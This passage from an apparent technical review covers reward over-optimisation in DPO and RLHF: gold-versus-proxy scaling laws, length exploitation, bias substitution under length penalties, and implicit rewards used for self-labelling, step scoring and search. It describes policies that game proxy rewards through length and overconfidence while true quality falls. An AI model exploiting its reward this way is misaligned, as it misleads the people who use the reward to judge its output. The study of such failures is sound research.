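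Over-optimisation can occur during DPO training, when the policy writes worse text as it moves away from the reference model. It can also occur afterwards, if the finished model's implicit reward is used as the target for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that DPO training over-optimises, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. There is very little evidence on whether a finished implicit reward is more or less prone to over-optimisation than an explicit reward model.

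### Gold and proxy rewards

The standard measurements come from explicit reward models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

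One of the prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Of 10 responses, the one ranked highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top response of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The top response of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, slightly above the sponge. The gold model also gives odd scores, then, and the experiment measures over-optimisation against those scores rather than human judgement.

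Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

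For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ whatever the reward model. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$. Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes 400 times as much sampling and gives worse responses. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ with a height of $bd$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, this peak is a gold reward of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4.

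Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, because random noise in the proxy's scores would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, while four times as much new data clearly helped. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score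 at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

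$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The KL budget should therefore grow like the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

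The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and explicit proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ is clearly wrong, as it explained only 57.1%. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

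The upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so within this theoretical model it limits DPO as much as RLHF. A real network can exceed the bound because it can use what it learns about some responses to estimate the value of others. The bound doesn't show whether implicit or explicit rewards generalise better in this way.

### DPO training also peaks and declines

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it never uses a reward model to score new text. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops widening the preferred summary's lead over the other once it reaches a fixed margin. For each method, they tried seven values of beta, which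 gave policies at different KL divergences from the reference model. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones for 256 prompts.

As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then dropped under all three methods. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, which is too early for overfitting from repeated examples. The 1B model over-optimised almost at once, while the 6.9B model was more resistant and showed little or no decline under IPO. The decline also appeared in a Gemma 2 model trained on HH-RLHF with DPO or SLiC.

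Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has essentially the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The fit is therefore evidence that the win rate peaks, but not that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n sampling.

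Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better. So a team can't find the peak by watching the reward accuracy in its training logs, and has to judge the text that the policy writes.

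The DPO curves differ from those in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiments because each point on a DPO curve is a newly trained policy with a different implicit reward. Gao and colleagues used one fixed reward model to score policies as they moved further from the initial policy.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO has a different problem, overfitting to the preference data. In its experiments, PPO suffered severe over-optimisation and DPO did better. The causes do differ, but that doesn't make DPO safe. A well-chosen DPO run can beat a badly over-optimised PPO run even if DPO's performance also peaks and then declines with further optimisation. Ivison and colleagues compared the two on many datasets and found PPO slightly ahead.

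### How unseen responses gain probability

RLHF finds overrated responses by sampling them from the policy and scoring them with the reward model. In DPO, such responses gain probability without being sampled, because the loss constrains only the responses in the data and the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1.

In a minimal example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the reverse. The loss is then lowest when these two responses have equal implicit rewards. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% minimises the loss, and so does one with 1%, 1% and 98%. The third response can therefore receive nearly all the probability even though it appears in no label. Contradictory labels keep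 the example simple, but the earlier examples of unseen responses showed that they aren't necessary.

They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem, a tree in which each path stands for a response. The network first had supervised training on three paths, then preference training on a single pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the pair, and the probability of the chosen path often fell. Repeated DPO runs reached different solutions, as expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

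Some decrease in the likelihood of the chosen responses is necessary. On real summaries, the win rate at first improved as this likelihood fell, and it declined only beyond a certain point.

A low beta makes mistakes about unseen text more costly. In the token-by-token derivation, the value of an unfinished response depends on every way of finishing it, including endings that appear nowhere in the data. Suppose that after some opening, 99% of the reference model's endings have a reward of 1, and the network wrongly gives the remaining 1% a reward of 3. The formula $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$ gives these values:

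| Beta | Value of the opening | Optimal probability of the overrated endings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 2.54 | Over 99.9% |

The error hardly matters at a beta of 1, but at 0.1 the policy favours the opening because of endings that the reference model almost never writes, and then it writes those endings. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this is how an implicit reward can fit the preference data well while the policy behaves badly.

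### Length exploitation

Length is the best-documented case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. Annotators only slightly prefer longer responses in both datasets. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. On HH-RLHF, this happened within the first tenth of an epoch.

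Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on responses the policy had written. A test on held-out pairs would not have revealed this dependence on length.

Part of that contrast follows from the sign of the average log-ratio per token. It is positive in the tuned policy's own text, which favours long answers, but negative in text sampled from the reference model, where longer answers tend to score lower. Anyone using the implicit reward for best-of-n should therefore check how it varies with length on candidates from the model that will supply them.

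To control length, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and derived the matching DPO loss. The quantity inside the logistic function becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the chosen response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, and the policy has less left to learn from the pair. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a 100-token difference in length counts for one unit of reward.

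The penalty kept answers close to their original length. The penalised models had win rates up to 20% better on HH-RLHF and 15% better on summaries than ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate in the first tenth of an epoch, while the penalised run was still improving after two epochs. However, the penalised models' implicit rewards still correlated strongly with length on the policies' own answers.

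The penalty also did not prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added it to their experiments, the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and they suspect that the penalty may even have made the decline worse. Without the penalty, they found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more at small KL divergences than at large ones. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels.

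### Penalties can shift the problem elsewhere

A model that can no longer gain reward through length may gain it in some other way, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They optimised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an explicit Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the overconfidence and lost accuracy came from the penalty rather than the reinforcement learning.

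Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true reward of every response is known, because the harm occurs in text that the newly optimised policy writes, which isn't in the fixed set. Comparing the policies' own text before and after the correction, while tracking other features such as confidence and flattery, can distinguish the two outcomes. Their proof of this covers both DPO and RLHF with an explicit reward.

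The experiment used only an explicit reward, so substitution in DPO remains a prediction. The prediction is reasonable because the length bias that Park and colleagues found was visible only in the policy's own answers. They measured length, win rate and KL divergence, but not confidence or factual accuracy, so it is unclear whether their penalty had a similar side effect. This gap is common. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published methods for correcting biases had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

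### Using a finished DPO model as the target

A DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so further over-optimisation can only come from optimising that reward more strongly, for example by lowering beta or picking the best of many samples. If the policy has already drifted towards overrated responses, the implicit reward scores those responses highly, and stronger optimisation selects more of them.

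Explicit reward models also overrate some responses, so the two kinds of reward need to be compared on how soon they fail under optimisation. An experiment could do this by labelling a set of response pairs with one gold model, training both kinds of reward model on them, optimising the same starting policy against each, and comparing the gold scores as the KL divergence grows. No published study appears to have done this. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used only explicit reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO training but did not optimise a policy against the resulting implicit reward.

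The best-of-$n$ test by Swamy and colleagues comes closest to comparing over-optimisation in the two kinds of reward. The explicit model picked better summaries than the implicit one when $n$ was large, which is where over-optimisation should appear, so the result counts in favour of explicit rewards. But the test covers only one task and small Pythia models. A less accurate scorer could also fall behind as $n$ grows, even if the summaries it picks never get worse.

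### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

For best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. For reinforcement learning, this isn't true. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the reward model also has to separate the responses that the policy is likely to write. They measure this by the *reward variance*,

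$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. If it is tiny, the policy gets almost no signal about which responses to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

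A reward model can be perfectly accurate even if the variance of its rewards is arbitrarily low. Squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order keeps accuracy at 100% but can make learning arbitrarily slow. Conversely, a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make learning fast if it gives one good response a far higher reward than everything else, because training soon makes that response common.

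They tested this by training Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with the explicit reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. The proxies had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback's. All rewards were on the same scale:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
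| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. Over the first epoch, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of responses. Its correlation with variance and accuracy combined was 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, two of them perfectly accurate by construction, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not generalise.

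The proxies' accuracy mattered more in longer runs. Gold scores levelled off sooner when policies were trained on a proxy than on the gold reward, and with some proxies they then fell. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own were poor training signals and tended to cause this decline, which a benchmark of other models' responses can fail to predict.

It is uncertain whether this favours explicit or implicit rewards. Explicit reward models had larger average margins on benchmark pairs, and if that carries over to the policy's own responses, the policy should learn faster from explicit rewards. But variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues also compared four publicly available reward models, and the best one for one starting policy was not the best for another. Faster learning isn't always good either, because the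 reward may be inaccurate. This was true of the reward model with the highest variance in that comparison, so training on it raised its own score the most but did not raise the gold score the most.

Even a high-variance implicit reward doesn't guarantee progress, because the DPO policy is already optimal for that reward under the original reference model and beta.

### A stronger penalty than KL divergence

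Three remedies change the training. The first targets the KL penalty, which only weakly penalises rare responses. In the example adapted earlier from Song and colleagues, a policy can move 9.5% of its probability to F, a response that the reference model writes about once in a million times, and still have the same DPO loss as the optimal policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a different measure of how far a policy has strayed from the data, the average of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses:

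| | Optimal policy | Policy that writes F |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Average probability ratio | 1.04 | About 9,000 |

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of each probability ratio, so a response that has become 95,000 times more likely adds only about 1 to the total. The same response raises the average ratio, which is the chi-squared divergence apart from constants, by far more.

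Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimisation, penalises both KL and chi-squared divergence from the reference model. It changes the DPO loss only by replacing $\beta \log z$ with $\beta(z + \log z)$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If beta is 0.1 and a response is to score one unit higher than another whose probability hasn't changed, DPO has to make it 22,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model, whereas the new formula requires a factor of only about 9. An overrated response therefore gains far less probability.

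If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the method is guaranteed to match a given good policy with an amount of data that depends on how well the reference model covers that policy, whereas DPO's guarantees need coverage of every policy that training might consider. This also implies that the trained policy won't be much worse than the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer such a strong guarantee if preferences don't follow any reward function.

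All of this concerns the quality of the policy. For scoring, the new formula alone doesn't change how responses to a prompt are ranked, because $z + \log z$ increases with $\log z$. The ranking can improve only if training with the new loss produces better probabilities.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy, proposed in 2024 by Zhihan Liu and colleagues among others, adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, this loss is lower when the policy keeps the reference model's responses likely. In the example, the two policies have the same DPO loss, but the average log-probability of the reference model's responses is −0.71 under the optimal policy and −0.81 under the one that writes F, so the added loss favours the optimal policy.

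The proofs that adding the supervised term prevents over-optimisation assume that the set of policies is convex (roughly, that a blend of any two policies in the set is also in the set). Language models with a fixed architecture don't satisfy this assumption. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it, and conclude that the supervised term isn't enough. Their result concerns the worst case, so the term may still help in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* included DPO with this term, under the name RPO. RPO beat PPO, but so did plain DPO.

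### Distilling an explicit reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, attribute the problem to the labels. They consider the case where each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely. Any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero then achieves the lowest possible DPO loss. Such a policy can put almost all its probability on responses that are not in the data, whatever the value of beta.

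Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and have the policy's implicit reward copy it. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with explicit rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the loss is

$$\left(r_1 - r_2 - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)^2$$

If the explicit model estimates that 80% of people prefer $y_1$, it scores $y_1$ 1.39 higher than the other response. Training stops widening the implicit reward gap when it reaches 1.39, whereas DPO with a single label would keep widening it. The pairs don't need human labels, so a team can add as many as it likes, and the explicit model has to score them only once. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the responses are diverse enough, minimising this loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the explicit model.

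The policy then inherits the explicit model's mistakes. To limit this, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses a family of plausible reward models and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one. In practice, this adds a KL term to the loss. Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO with unbiased preference data and significantly better with biased data, especially in the pessimistic version.

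Distillation might also make the implicit reward a better scorer, since it learns graded differences instead of binary labels. But a team that has trained the explicit reward model for distillation can already use that model as a scorer.

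## What happens when implicit rewards are put to use

Researchers have used implicit rewards to label new training data, score the steps of a solution, steer a larger model and choose which preference pairs to train on. These uses usually improved results, but most studies compared the implicit reward with a simpler method or with no scorer at all, which are easier to beat than a good explicit reward model. In some of the most successful cases, developers had also trained the scorer specifically to score instead of reusing a chat model.

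### A policy that labels its own responses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found that a DPO model can improve by labelling its own responses, at least for two rounds. Their method, DICE, starts with a DPO-tuned policy and its reference model. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward, minus a penalty for length, scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new preference pair.
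3. Some of the original preference pairs join the new ones, to stop the policy from forgetting what it learned from them.
4. DPO trains the policy on this mixture, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.

In the next round, the implicit reward compares the new policy with the one before it.

The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ per character. Without it, the chosen responses for Zephyr 7B Beta were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE searches for the $\alpha$ that brings this average difference closest to zero, which needs no retraining. An $\alpha$ of 0.023 reduced the difference to −21 characters.

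The team tested DICE on Zephyr and on a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For comparison, they also prompted each policy to grade its own responses from 0 to 5, and used those grades as labels. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
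| Zephyr, prompted grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Llama 3, implicit reward | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama 3, prompted grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs raised Llama 3 only to 21.04% and sharply lowered Zephyr to 4.96%. DICE also helped on Arena-Hard, where two rounds raised Zephyr from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama 3 from 22.3% to 39.1%.

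For Zephyr, most of the gain depended on the length penalty. When the team used neither the penalty nor the original pairs, one round raised the length-corrected win rate only from 12.69% to 13.32%. Adding the penalty brought it to 18.88%. The plain implicit reward raised the uncorrected win rate from 10.7% to 15.4%, but little of that improvement remained after correcting for length. But doubling the penalty shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and cut the corrected win rate to 14.40%.

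DICE is one of the few studies here with an explicit reward model as a control. It trained one from Zephyr's starting model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, then compared the implicit reward and the explicit model with GPT-4o's labels on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs and the explicit model on 62.4%. Another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, reached 65.6%.

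The choice of test pairs probably favored the implicit reward, though. The pairs came from the dataset DICE built in its first round, so each one consisted of the responses that the length-adjusted implicit reward had ranked highest and lowest out of 16. A scorer is usually more accurate on pairs that it scores far apart, and the explicit models' scores weren't used to choose the pairs. Randomly drawn pairs would make a fairer test. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the explicit model's labels. Lin and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of labels, with a smaller model, and the explicit labels produced the better policy.

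### Why self-labelling helps and then stops helping

A policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so a further round can change it only because the set-up changes. Suppose DPO has trained $\pi_\theta$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with coefficient $\beta$. The next round uses $\pi_\theta$ as the new reference model and maximises the same implicit reward with coefficient $\beta'$. The optimum is then

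$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta'} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1+\beta/\beta'}$$

If the two coefficients are equal, the exponent is 2. A response that became three times as likely in the first round is then nine times as likely as it was originally, before rescaling. A third round raises the exponent to 3, and a fourth to 4. A smaller $\beta'$ raises it more in a single round. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 0.01$, the exponent is 11 after the second round.

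The new round therefore extrapolates the change that the first round made, including its errors, without any new information about what people prefer. In the following made-up example, DPO doubles the probability of a good response, but it also makes a rare, overrated response five times as likely:

| | Good | Ordinary | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.010 |
| After DPO | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
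| After round 1 | 0.737 | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| After round 2 | 0.642 | 0.024 | 0.334 |
| After round 3 | 0.433 | 0.004 | 0.563 |

The good response becomes more likely at first, mostly by taking probability from the ordinary one. But the overrated response's probability grows by a larger factor each round, and by round 3 the policy generates it more than half the time.

DICE's results rise and fall in a similar way, but extrapolated errors may not have caused the drop. The team suspects that reusing the same prompts in every round was partly responsible. DICE also differs from the idealised calculation because it trains on labels instead of computing the optimum and uses some outside information. The original pairs contain real preference labels, and the length penalty corrects a bias that can't be detected from the implicit reward alone, which would explain why the penalty mattered so much.

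Chen and colleagues give another reason why training on the policy's own responses should help. If the policy often writes a bad response that never appears in a fixed dataset, training on that dataset may never make the response less likely, whereas sampling from the policy will soon produce it. They are right, but the response becomes less likely only if the labeller ranks it low. When the implicit reward is used to label responses, one whose probability DPO raised by mistake gets a high reward and is likely to be labelled "chosen".

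The same team also tried reinforcement learning (PPO) with Zephyr's implicit reward. The length-corrected win rate rose slightly, from 12.69% to 13.32%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. They used recommended settings and say more tuning might help, so this is weak evidence against using implicit rewards in PPO.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

For maths problems, a *process reward model* scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the whole solution. Step scores are more informative, but labelling every step takes a lot of work. One common method, Math-Shepherd, labels a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and checking how often the answer is right. For a ten-step solution, eight completions per step means 80 extra completions.

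Yuan and colleagues avoid this cost by training a log-ratio on whole solutions and then reading off its value step by step. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked the final answers. They then trained copies of that model with DPO, with two other preference losses called KTO and NCA, or with cross-entropy, which needs no pairs. For a solution with label $l$, equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the cross-entropy loss is

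$$-\,l \log \sigma(\hat r) - (1-l) \log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)$$

This raises the log-ratio for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps.

The team used these scores for best-of-n sampling on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with solutions by three different models and $n$ equal to 4, 16 or 64. They also had each trained scorer solve the problems itself:

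| Training loss | Accuracy of the solutions it picked | Accuracy of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

Without selection, the three models averaged 39.1%, so all the scorers helped. The DPO version also beat the explicit models. The Math-Shepherd model that the team trained on the same problems and solutions got 47.8%, three ready-made outcome reward models got about 47%, and the best ready-made process models got 49.1%. Data collection and training took about 39 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy version.

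These results support using the log-ratio to build a reward model, but they don't show that a chat model trained with DPO would be an equally good scorer. The models were trained on checked maths solutions, and the best scorer became so much worse at solving problems that nobody would release it as a chatbot. The one version that improved at solving problems, KTO, was the worst scorer. The study also didn't compare them with an explicit outcome reward model trained on the same correct and incorrect solutions, so the maths-specific data may explain part of their lead over the ready-made outcome models.

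The starting model scores 45.8% in the table using only its own probabilities, almost as good as the ready-made outcome models. This suggests that a strong model already assigns higher probability to correct steps than to incorrect ones. Consistent with this, removing the reference model from the trained DPO scorer didn't reduce its accuracy. On RewardBench, removing it lowered performance only slightly in Reasoning but greatly in Safety, so leaving it out may not work outside maths and code. Keeping the reference model adds relatively little compute when the model generating the solutions is large. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, it added only about 10% to the total compute for best-of-n sampling.

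### Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used the same kind of scorer in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, trains a policy and a separate implicit reward model. The policy generates several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. PRIME uses these correctness labels to update the reward model, whose log-ratios then give a reward for every token. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines these token rewards with a reward for the correct answer and evaluates each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

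Unlike pure self-labelling, PRIME gets new information in every round. If the policy learns to earn high token rewards with wrong answers, the answer checks will label those solutions as incorrect, and the reward model can learn from them. This makes PRIME less vulnerable to over-optimisation than a fixed scorer.

PRIME raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's average score on several maths and coding benchmarks by 15.1%, according to the paper. The model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* reports a rise of 16.7 points, from 32.2 to 48.9. Reinforcement learning with answer checks alone would also have produced some improvement, so these figures don't measure the contribution of the implicit rewards. PRIME's model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose developers used a 72-billion-parameter explicit reward model trained on 618,000 examples. PRIME's reward model started from the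 fine-tuned policy and needed no separate training data. But the two projects used different fine-tuning data, problems and numbers of samples, so this isn't a controlled comparison of implicit and explicit rewards.

PRIME requires answers that can be marked right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which take a series of actions, by training the log-ratio with a DPO-style loss on pairs of complete attempts at the same task. The loss requires only that one attempt be better than the other. The paper shows that the sum of the step rewards follows the Bradley-Terry model. This makes the total meaningful but, as with tokens, doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the actions.

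Some training methods use implicit rewards without relying on them to judge responses. Wang's method, GIFT, adjusts the policy until its standardised implicit rewards match those from an explicit reward model or an answer check. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GIFT scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval after correction for length, compared with 35.3% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But all the information about which responses were better came from the explicit reward, so the result isn't evidence that implicit rewards score responses well.

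### How stable token scores are

Using each token's log-ratio as its reward assumes that DPO credits the right tokens. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) found in *Se-DPO* that the credit shifts a lot during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and tracked the size of each token's implicit reward on 200 other samples at 15 checkpoints. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end.

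The Se-DPO method recalculates the importance of tokens throughout training. A small network assigns each token a weight based on the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Uncertainty matters because token rewards varied most between checkpoints at positions where it was high. The weights average 1 within each response, so they redistribute importance without changing the total.

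With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO won 47.4% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 38.2% for DPO. It also scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard (43.3% against 36.2%), but lower on MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark (6.9 against 8.2 out of 10). Its MT-Bench score was also lower than DPO's in a second run with different preference labels, where its weakest categories were reasoning, coding and maths, subjects where crediting the right step should matter most.

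Zhao and colleagues also tested fixed weights, which did only slightly better than DPO. They conclude that credit must keep changing as the policy learns. However, they fixed the weights after a warm-up of about 4% of training, when implicit rewards had barely moved from zero. Weights from a finished DPO model might have done much better. They also report that the token ranking gets closer to the final checkpoint's during training, but it would have to match by the end even if the final ranking were wrong. No one labelled which tokens made the responses better or worse. The results are a good reason not to take token scores from a half-trained policy, but they don't show that a finished policy's scores are accurate.

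### Steering a large model with two small ones

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, used the implicit reward of a small DPO model to improve a larger model's responses without training the larger model. The search typically keeps four unfinished responses. The large model writes four 30-token continuations of each, and the search keeps the four of the resulting 16 texts with the highest log-ratio of probability under the small DPO model to probability under its reference model. This repeats until the responses are complete.

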